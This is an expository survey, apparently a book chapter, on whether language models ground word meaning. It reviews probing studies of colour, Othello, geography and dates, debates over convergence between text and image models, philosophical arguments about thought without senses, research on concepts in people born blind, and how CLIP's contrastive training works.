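In both spaces, red–orange is shorter than red–blue and orange–blue, but the two spaces order red–blue and orange–blue differently. Two of the three comparisons therefore match and one doesn't, so τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders average 0. With only three distances, a random order matches perfectly one time in six, so a real experiment needs many more colours.

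Neither method shows whether the model uses the information. To test that, researchers intervene by changing an internal state while the model is running and watching the output. If someone alters the vector for "Paris" until a probe's output puts the city in Japan, and the model then writes that people there speak Japanese, the altered state helped produce that answer.

### Colours and directions

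Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the distances among 18 common English colour words in human perception with those in text-only language models. For the perceptual distances, they used a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. They placed each word at the average position of its samples in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look. For the models' distances, they put every colour word into the same set of simple sentences and took its vectors from BERT and two similar models, all small by current standards.

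BERT's best layer reached a modest but statistically significant correlation (τ = 0.24), which was no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours. The agreement came mostly from broad clusters. For example, "violet" was near "purple" and "pink" and far from "olive" and "black" in both spaces. The order within clusters didn't match consistently.

A linear probe from the vectors to the colour coordinates explained a share of the variation that was 0.76 higher with the correct colours than with shuffled ones. Simple counts of neighbouring words scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same test, so most of this colour information was available without a neural network. The counts did worse on the comparison of distances (0.11 to 0.17), where larger versions of BERT also did better than smaller ones.

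Abdou and colleagues also examined why some colour words match better than others. Words matched less well if they often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", and better if they describe many different things. We would expect this if the structure comes from people describing what they see.

If a model has already recovered the right structure from text, it should need only a few examples to connect words to something outside the text. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They wrote out small grids as text, showed a model a few in which a word such as "left" labelled a position, and then tested it on a related word such as "right". They did the same with colour words and numerical colour codes. Smaller models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, got several words right that it had not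 been shown. The model may have memorised some of the colour answers, because web pages often list colour codes beside colour names, but memorisation is a less plausible explanation for the grid results.

### A game board inside a model

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

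For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million lists of Othello moves, generated by choosing legal moves at random. The model received no rules and no picture of a board. Each of the 60 playable squares was an arbitrary token, so the model started with no information that C4 is next to C5.

The model's top choice for the next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. To test whether it had memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate on the test games was only 0.02%.

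The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, while the same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on an untrained network.

The experiment's strongest evidence comes from an intervention. Li and colleagues chose a square, adjusted the model's internal state until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc, and let the model continue. They then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves. If its predictions had stayed the same, the average would have been 2.68. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 errors instead of 2.59), which the model could not have been recalling from training.

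The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work well when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "the opponent's". The model predicts both players' moves, so the same colour is "mine" on one turn and "the opponent's" on the next. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

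The result holds for more than one kind of network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on the game and found that they learned very similar features of the board. Othello is still an unusually favourable case, because every game record is complete and the rules have no exceptions.

### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for spatial and temporal structure in Llama 2, a family of Meta language models trained on ordinary text. They gave the models tens of thousands of names of places, people, artworks and news events, then trained linear probes to predict a location or a date from the vector at each name's last token.

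The table gives R², the share of the variation that a probe explains, for the smallest and largest models. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The last two columns give, for the largest model, the share of other items whose predictions are closer to an item's correct answer than the item's own prediction is. Lower is better, and random guessing scores 0.5.

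| What the probe predicts | R², smallest model | R², largest model | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
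| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The last column addresses an objection that Gurnee and Tegmark raise themselves. If the model stored only which country each place is in, a probe could still learn from its training examples where France is and put every French town in the middle of it. The resulting map would look fairly accurate, but the geography would have come from the probe. So Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. For the other datasets, they left out a state, borough, century, decade or year.

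When parts of the data were left out of the probes' training, accuracy on the missing parts barely fell for dates. It fell more for places, and for New York it was close to random guessing. For missing countries and states, the probes tended to get the direction right but not the exact position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe has to learn to convert into latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that a hierarchy of regions that ignores national borders could produce the same result.

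They also found single neurons that responded to dates or locations. In one test, they gave the smallest model a prompt stating that a famous work "was written in 19" and held one of these neurons at different values. This changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. The model evidently uses that neuron for dates, but the test doesn't show that it uses an internal map to give directions.

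### Do models of text and images converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models of text and models of images are developing similar structure because both kinds of data reflect the same world, and that this will continue as models improve. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Text and images correspond to the shadows, and under the hypothesis, models trained on either would converge on a statistical model of the world that produces them.

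Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer internal structures work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best structure, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Some models learn by distinguishing pairs of things that occur close together from random pairs. In the idealised world, the best such model gives two things *a* and *b* a similarity of

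log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ]

plus a constant, where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur close together. If mugs and kettles occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the result is log 4, or about 1.39. It is the same for photographs as for words, because each photograph has exactly one word to match it. Real photographs and descriptions don't pair up like this, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. Words can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech.

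To measure convergence in real models, researchers took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar images and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own. The score is the proportion of these neighbours that match, averaged over all the images. For example, a photograph of a mug scores 0.3 if three of its ten nearest images have captions among the ten nearest to its own caption. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

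Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. But the highest agreement score was 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is weak agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

Later work has disputed how much the models share. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can score higher by chance, because their longer vectors inflate some measures and their additional layers give researchers more chances to find a good match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and counted only the similarity above what shuffled pairs produce. On one measure of overall geometry, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by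 shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which things are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours match in detail. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With millions of images, a vision model tends to pick a car in the same pose, while a language model tends to pick a caption about the same make. When they increased the collection to 15 million, the score for vision-language pairs fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in similar tests on large collections.

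The agreement between text and images did hold steady when Koepke and colleagues always took the nearest 1% of the collection as the neighbourhood. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found may be agreement about broad categories. Longer captions helped, but there was little further gain beyond 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

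Researchers also dispute whether language models agree more with vision models as they become more able. Koepke and colleagues found that this agreement levels off in recent language models when they measure ability by tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this to the short and noisy Wikipedia captions. With careful human descriptions, they found a correlation of 0.66 between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model. The correlation was still 0.59 when they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics test, which makes sense if the shared structure concerns what things are like.

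Herbst and colleagues measured agreement above 0.3 between text and image models when the captions were good, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind. This makes the original 0.16 look less discouraging. But they again used collections of 1,024 pairs, so the objection about fine detail remains unanswered.

Two other studies support part of the hypothesis. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) allowed several captions per image and several images per caption, and found shared structure that reflected subtle human judgements about which captions and images belong together. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models trained separately on different data learn the same structure, up to a rotation, if the data show the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of that world. Ordinary next-token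 prediction was an inefficient way to learn this structure. A text model with 109 million parameters, trained to predict vectors instead of tokens, agreed with vision models better than language models 660 times its size did.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the possible standards from weak to strong in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They observe that the hypothesis is that models agree by the strongest standard, while its main evidence, shared neighbours, meets only one of the weaker ones. On the current evidence, models of text and images agree about broad categories such as cars and dogs, but much less about how one car differs from another.

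### Accurate predictions without a coherent map

A model can also recover enough structure to predict well and still get the underlying system wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained models on records of New York taxi rides, written as turn-by-turn directions. The models gave good directions, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from those directions included streets that could not exist.

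The tests evaluate sequences instead of single predictions. If two routes end at the same corner and have the same destination, any continuation that is valid after one is valid after the other, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. If two routes end at different corners, some continuation is valid after only one of them, and the model should tell which. A model can fail both tests and still nearly always choose a valid next turn, because many turns are valid at most corners. The failures matter in unusual situations, and the taxi models handled detours badly.

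In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested how a trained model generalizes from very little new data. They repeatedly gave the model a small invented dataset and examined how it extended the pattern. A model that has learned how a system works should extend the pattern in ways that fit the system. One of their models had learned to predict the orbits of planets. When they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity.

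This is a problem for the analogy between learning from text and inferring gravity from the moon's positions. The model was given positions and predicted new ones well, but apparently by using rules that worked only for that task. Astronomers also predicted the planets' positions this way for a long time before Newton. The taxi and planet models were also trained on narrow data, whereas a chatbot that has read physics textbooks can state Newton's law. The experiments therefore show that accurate prediction is poor evidence of coherent structure, but not that large language models lack such structure.

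*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that a model used to make decisions may depend more on tracking the right states than on predicting the right pixels. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models with adversarial sequences, which are valid sequences chosen to make a model produce an invalid next step. It warns that probes can make a model's representation of the world seem sounder than it is, and cites evidence that even the Othello model's representation of the board is fragmented. This is compatible with the earlier results, because a patchwork of local rules could get nearly every square right without forming one consistent board.

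### Does a matching structure refer to anything?

The permutation argument applies even to a perfect match, as Othello shows. Turning the board through 180 degrees leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged, so we could swap the name of every square with that of the opposite square without changing the full set of legal games. Nothing in 20 million random games determines which corner of a real board is "A1". The researchers supplied that connection when they labelled the squares for the probe.

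If we already knew that a set of vectors stood for cities on Earth, there might be only one good way to match them to places on a globe, because the layout of cities, like most of the world, is not very symmetrical. But whether the vectors stand for cities is what is in dispute. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) criticizes the Platonic hypothesis on this point, arguing that finding similar internal structures in different models is not enough without an account of what fixes the content of those structures.

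The structure might still matter to such an account. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* treats the relations among a model's states as what makes any reference it inherits from human language usable. On this view, a map of city vectors helps the model use the name "Paris" correctly once something other than the map has made the name refer to the city.

For Coelho Mollo and Millière, grounding depends on whether the model uses a state that carries information about the world and whether training selected the state because it carries that information. Interventions like the one on the Othello board can show that the model uses the state. Examining the finished model's vectors can't show why the state was selected, because that happened during training.

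## Do concepts require sensory experience?

A language model's vectors for colour words partly reproduce how people perceive colours, and a person born blind can learn from conversation that orange is closer to red than to blue. Neither the model nor the person has seen red, and whether they have the concept of red, or only part of it, depends on what concepts are. Many psychologists treat a concept as a mental representation that someone uses to think about a kind of thing, such as dogs or justice, but they disagree about whether these representations consist of sensory material.

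### Barsalou's theory of simulation

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou has argued since 1999 that concepts depend to a large extent on sensory experience. He summarises the theory in an entry on grounded cognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. When someone meets a dog, her brain enters perceptual, motor and emotional states, which she stores in memory. If the memory later becomes active, it partly replays the meeting, and Barsalou calls this replay a simulation. After many meetings, the memories combine, perhaps with the label "dog", into a concept that she can use to think about dogs in general or to plan what to do if one approaches.

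The main alternative is that people think in amodal symbols, which belong to no particular sense. On this view, seeing a dog activates a symbol for dogs, but the symbol is no more visual than the word "dog". Barsalou thinks there is little evidence that the brain contains such symbols. Other researchers think the brain uses both, relying mainly on amodal symbols and only a little on simulations. Activity in sensory areas of the brain doesn't easily show which view is right, because the simulation could be a side effect of understanding a word, much as the word "lemon" can make someone's mouth water.

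Abstract concepts are especially hard to explain in terms of sensory experience, since justice, for example, doesn't look or smell like anything. Barsalou replies that theories of amodal symbols have explained abstract concepts even less well.

His theory belongs to a larger group of related theories. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, describe four related theses that cognition involves the body (embodied), its surroundings (embedded), action (enacted) and tools (extended).

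### Chalmers's thinker without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) argues that a being could think even if it had never had the capacity to sense. Critics of language models can use the opposite claim, that thought requires senses, to argue that the models don't think because they have no senses.

Chalmers counts almost anything as sensing, including input from the outside world, sensory experience, picture-like representations and awareness of one's own body. He then imagines a "pure thinker", which has never had any of these and has no mental imagery either. His argument runs as follows:

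1. We can conceive of a pure thinker.
2. If we can conceive of something, it is possible unless we have a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. We have no such reason in this case.
4. Therefore, pure thinkers are possible, and thinking doesn't require senses.

For the first premise, he asks us to imagine an AI system with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna gave an older example, a man created fully formed in empty air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he feels nothing. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm his own existence. This case is less extreme because the man has senses he isn't using.

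Chalmers focuses mainly on the third premise. He considers several theories that might rule out pure thinkers and finds that each works better for some thoughts than for others. Barsalou's theory is plausible for the concept of red but much less so for the concept of two, and Chalmers adds that even Barsalou allows that AI systems might have amodal concepts. Externalism makes a good case that thinking about water requires some connection to water, but not that thinking "two plus two is four" requires a connection to anything outside the thinker. Theories that base thought on the body or on action have the same limitation.

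Scientists might still discover that all human thinking depends on a hidden process that requires senses. Someone could then say that an AI system without this process is only "schminking", not thinking. Chalmers answers that a system thinks if it meets all our ordinary criteria for thinking, and that even if it only schminks, it is on a par with people who think.

The first premise seems more vulnerable than Chalmers allows. A pocket calculator adds numbers without thinking about them, so a sceptic can say that we have imagined a machine that produces proofs and merely assumed that it thinks. Chalmers describes his arguments as far from conclusive and presents them as a challenge to the other side. He thinks a human born without any working senses would very likely never learn to think, but his conclusion is about what is possible for some thinker, not how people develop.

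### What such a thinker could and could not think

A language model at least receives text, so Chalmers also considers a "thinker/talker", a pure thinker that can read and write. The table compares the thoughts available to each kind of thinker.

| Subject of the thought | Pure thinker | Thinker that also has text |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, logic, causes, itself | Yes | Yes |
| Barack Obama, water | Only through a description, such as "the stuff that is so-and-so" | Yes, through other people's use of the words |
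| Red, loud, painful | Partly, through mathematical structure | Partly, also by relying on people who have the experience |
| Walking, dancing | Partly, as theory | Partly, as theory |
| Space | Mathematically | Mathematically, and perhaps no further |
| "That mug", pointing at one it sees | No | No, but it can take up another speaker's "that mug" |

The entries for "red" rely on a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can use the word "red" expertly, but she doesn't fully have the concept until she sees something red.

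Chalmers says that language models' lack of senses is no reason to deny that they think, though he doesn't claim that they do. If they do, he says, their concepts of colours and bodily actions are probably incomplete.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) agrees with him that a body is unnecessary, but holds that grounding is necessary. It argues that an intelligent agent needs motivation, which requires preferring some states of affairs to others, and that a system that only manipulates symbols has no way to assign values to states. But if a pure thinker could want to finish a proof, it would have motivation without any connection to an environment. Anyone who rejects this possibility needs to explain why the proof couldn't matter to such a thinker.

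### How closely models' ratings match people's

If Chalmers is right about the gaps, we might expect models to know less about how things feel and how people handle them than about whether those things are pleasant or exciting. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models' and people's ratings of about 4,442 English words.

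The human ratings came from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how good, exciting or easy to imagine they are. Xu and colleagues used seven of these qualities, which they call non-sensorimotor. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word stands for through each of six senses and through actions with each of five body parts. For example, someone might rate how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso.

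Xu and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and to PaLM and Gemini from Google, all now several generations old. They had to reword the questions to ask how much "human beings" experience each thing, because the models kept replying that they had no body.

People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of features on which they found no credible evidence that the model agreed with people less than other people did.

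| Model | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

For vision, touch and actions of the hand or arm, GPT-4's ratings agreed with individual people's ratings more than those people's ratings agreed with one another. A rating near the average usually matches any one person's rating better than another person's rating does, which makes this result less surprising.

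A representational similarity analysis, which compares how all the words are arranged, gave slightly different results. In the OpenAI models, similarity to people fell a little from non-sensorimotor to sensory features, then steeply for motor features. In the Google models, it fell steeply from non-sensorimotor to sensory features, then stayed about the same from sensory to motor features.

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why motor features might be especially hard for models. People may write less about how they move, or concepts of actions may depend more on having a body. For the second, they cite evidence that damage to the brain's motor cortex impairs the processing of action words. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, since a model would fail in the same way if the information were missing from its training text.

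The ratings also measure knowledge about experience rather than experience itself. A model can give "rose" a high rating for smell because people write about the smell of roses. Similarly, Mary could do well on this test before ever seeing color.

### Did training on images help?

Xu and colleagues also examined whether training on images brings a model closer to people. As far as they knew, GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on both images and text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. If images helped, GPT-4 should improve on GPT-3.5 mostly in features related to vision.

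The researchers measured how visual each feature is by correlating people's ratings for it with their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy something is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. Across the 18 features, this correlation explained about 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and about 26% in how much Gemini improved on PaLM.

The pattern fits the idea that images helped, but this is not a clean experiment. GPT-4 was a newer and more capable model than GPT-3.5 in general, and the companies have not published enough about their training to separate the effect of images from everything else. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the analysis a pilot. They also report that a later model, DeepSeek-V3, performed about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 takes only text, so images are evidently not the only way to reach that level. (A better test would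 train two otherwise identical models with and without images, as some studies of word learning do.)

### When nobody mentions the senses

The Lancaster questions specify which sense the model should consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested what models produce without this help. It used abstract words because people seem to understand a word like "art" partly through particular paintings, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe.

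In the first experiment, 21 models listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: sensory and motor; internal states and emotions; social; and verbal associations. For "justice", "anger" would count as an emotion, while "fairness" might count as a verbal association. For each noun, the researchers compared the share of the models' answers in each category with the share from an earlier study of people.

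A high correlation means that models give emotional answers for the same words as people do, and likewise for the other categories. The estimated correlation between two separate groups of people is 0.97, but no model exceeded 0.37. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words and different categories, the best model scored 0.33, compared with 0.91 for people. In the first experiment, the models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer internal states and emotions. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

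Chlapanis and colleagues then asked the same models to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly each of 751 nouns relates to each of 14 qualities, including colour, emotion and morality. This time the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better.

The contrast suggests that models have much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do unless someone asks for it. Chlapanis and colleagues found some support for this inside two of Google's Gemma models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors into features that people can often interpret. For most of the 14 qualities, they found a feature whose correlation with human ratings was about 0.6 to 0.8.

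They blame the gap on training models to predict text, and doubt that more of the same training will close it. But companies also fine-tune chatbots to give general answers, which could lead a chatbot to define "justice" where a person would remember something unfair. Translation may also have lowered the scores in the first experiment, since people responded to German words and the models received English translations. Translation probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because the second experiment found one of similar size.

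### Teaching a model to give human ratings

Fine-tuning can also bring a model's ratings closer to people's. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on people's sensory and motor ratings of 2,358 English words. On a test set of 1,572 words, the similarity between the model's and people's arrangements of the words rose from 0.192 to 0.724.

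Another version, trained on Dutch ratings, reached 0.577 on the English test, so the model had not just memorised ratings for particular English words. The Dutch version was trained only on sensory ratings, but its similarity to people on motor features still rose from 0.105 to 0.345.

The gains depended much more on the form of the task. A version trained on sensory information in a question-and-answer format barely improved at giving ratings, and on five of the eleven features it did no better than the original model. Taste was difficult even for the English version, whose correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues think this is because people rate most words very low for taste, which leaves a model little to learn from.

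Fine-tuning trained the model on human ratings but gave it no new senses. A model's agreement with such ratings is therefore weak evidence that it has sensory experience. If the model disagrees with them, that is also only weak evidence that it would need a body to do better.

GPT-4o mini accepts images, but before fine-tuning, its ratings for vision had a slightly negative correlation with people's (−0.08). Whatever it learned from images did not automatically give it human-like answers about which words are visual.

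### What people born blind know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow but might take "yellow" to describe their texture. Later research shows that people born blind know far more about appearance than Locke supposed.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals, first by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

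If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", they should know most about whatever is easiest to describe. Colour was easiest for sighted people to describe: they labelled their colour piles in a word or two and mostly chose the same labels, while their labels for shape were long and varied. But blind and sighted people disagreed most about colour.

Kim and colleagues propose that blind people instead infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can work out that they have feathers and wings. Blind and sighted participants differed in ways that fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants answered that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind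 people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Colour is harder to infer this way, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

Kim and colleagues can't fully rule out the Lockean explanation that a sighted person can connect "polar bears are white" to a memory of white and a blind person can't. But blind people understand a good deal about colour. For example, they know that two bananas are likely to be the same colour and why, according to a National Eye Institute summary of later research (2021).

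People born blind can also reason about the colours of objects that people make. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Blind participants' estimates correlated with those of a sighted comparison group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

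GPT-4 answered the same questions, and its estimates correlated with those of both groups at 0.50 on average. Hauptman and colleagues say their version was trained only on text, although Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 as a model with visual training. For the differences within pairs, GPT-4's estimates correlated with those of blind people (0.60) but not significantly with those of sighted people (0.23). We would expect this if GPT-4 and blind people both relied on language where sighted people relied on memory. Hauptman and colleagues nevertheless think that GPT-4 and blind people learn from language in partly different ways.

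Blind people may also know a visual fact without using it much. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them. Similarly, models can rate a word's sensory qualities without mentioning them in their own lists. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted*, blind people listed fewer perceptual features of animals than sighted people did, though the two groups shared a lot of knowledge.

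Brain studies suggest that blind people don't treat visual words as purely abstract. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that their brains respond differently to "rainbow", which they can't perceive, than to "freedom" or "rain". *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* notes that some areas involved in vision represent the shapes of objects in both blind and sighted people. Activity in these areas therefore doesn't have to be a replay of something the person once saw, which weakens one line of evidence for Barsalou's view.

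People born blind are only partly comparable to language models, because they can touch a cat, hear it and pick it up. Barsalou can argue that they build their concept of cats from these experiences. Their knowledge shows that concepts of visible things don't require sight, but not that someone could acquire concepts without any senses, as a text-only model would have to unless we count text as a sense.

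### Thought, consciousness and the body

People born blind lack part of the sighted concept of red, but they still think, and they can think about red things. Likewise, a language model's low scores on sensory and motor ratings may show that its knowledge is patchy, but they don't prove that it doesn't think.

Grounded content doesn't show that a system is conscious. People process some sensory information without being aware of it. A robot vacuum cleaner can have an internal state that registers walls and turns it away from them, but few people would conclude that it feels anything when it hits one.

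Some writers tie consciousness, or sentience, to the body. Chalmers quotes the philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who wrote in 2022 that language models have "no stable body or abiding world to be sentient of". If they mean that models have nothing to be aware of, Avicenna's floating man suggests a reply, since he is aware of himself without perceiving his body or the world. Chalmers imagines pure thinkers as conscious in this way, with experiences of thinking and reasoning.

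Discussing Descartes's idea of immortal souls, the philosopher Catherine Wilson argues that perception, sensation and emotion register what happens in our nerves and brain, so a mind that survived the body would feel neither pain nor pleasure. At most, it would be capable of imageless thought and intellectual memory. Chalmers agrees that a pure thinker would probably not have much fun, but denies that it would have almost no inner life.

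Wilson's argument works better for sentience in the narrow sense, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, than for consciousness in general. But even for sentience, it only describes how feelings arise in creatures with nerves, and showing that they can't arise any other way would take a further argument.

The Blog of the APA's *I, Large Language Model* (2025) draws on Searle and Harnad to argue that because manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, it isn't enough to establish consciousness. This is a reasonable warning against inferring consciousness from fluent writing, but it doesn't show that a language model is unconscious. Connecting the model's symbols to cameras and motors wouldn't show that it had become conscious, either.

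Chalmers's main argument doesn't depend on his view of consciousness. He points out that pure thinkers would be possible even if all conscious experience were sensory, as long as a being with no conscious experience could think. Someone can therefore accept that thought doesn't require senses and still believe that consciousness does.

Models that accept images raise a further puzzle. An image file and a text that spells out the same image data both reach a model as sequences of numbers, and the model may process them in similar ways. If models can have sensory experiences at all, it is unclear why only the image should produce one. Chalmers considers three answers:

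- Neither kind of input gives a model sensory experiences or concepts.
- Both kinds can, so a text-only model could in a sense perceive an image that someone had translated into text.
- Only images can, because images and text play different roles in the system.

He leaves the question open but leans towards the second answer. Asking the model would not help much to settle it. When Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its estimate for instruction manuals, it wrote, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". They had shown it no manuals, and people often explain their guesses in the same words.

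## How does a model learn to connect words with what it sees?

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, learn to connect words with what they see by training on images paired with captions. The images help show what a word refers to, which text alone can leave open. If "mug" referred to kettles and the meanings of the other words changed to match, a text about kitchens would look the same, but in a collection of captioned photographs "mug" would appear beside pictures of kettles. Most vision-language models either match whole images with whole captions or feed pieces of an image to a language model along with the words.

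### Matching images with captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and their captions on the web. It has two networks: one turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Both networks learn through contrastive training. Each training step compares every image in a batch with every caption in that batch, then adjusts both networks so that matching vectors become more similar and mismatched ones less similar.

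Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, write out the loss for a model of this type. For a batch of *N* pairs with image vectors *v* and caption vectors *u*, the first half of the loss measures how well each image picks out its caption:

L(image) = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [ exp(*v*ᵢ · *u*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ / τ) ]

The second half, L(caption), measures how well the model matches each caption to its image, so its denominator sums over the images instead. The full loss is the average of the two halves. The vectors usually have length 1, which makes *v* · *u* their cosine similarity. The temperature, τ, controls how much a small difference in similarity affects the loss.

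Suppose a batch contains two pairs, and the networks currently give these similarities:

| | "a chipped mug" | "a steel kettle" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of the mug | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the kettle | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If τ is 0.1, the mug photo's similarities become 3 and 1. Their exponentials are 20.1 and 2.7, so the correct caption gets a probability of 20.1/22.8, or 0.88. The kettle photo's caption also gets 0.88, so L(image) is −log 0.88, or about 0.13.

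Matching captions to photos works less well. "A chipped mug" gives its photo a probability of only 0.73, because it is also fairly similar to the kettle photo, while "a steel kettle" gives its photo 0.95. This makes L(caption) about 0.18 and the full loss about 0.15. A model that guessed would have a loss of 0.69. If training lowers the similarity between the kettle photo and "a chipped mug" from 0.2 to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.09. Swapping the captions at the original similarities would raise the loss to 2.15, so training favors the given pairing of words and pictures over the swapped one.

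After training, the model can label a new photo by comparing it with the vectors for several possible labels and choosing the closest.

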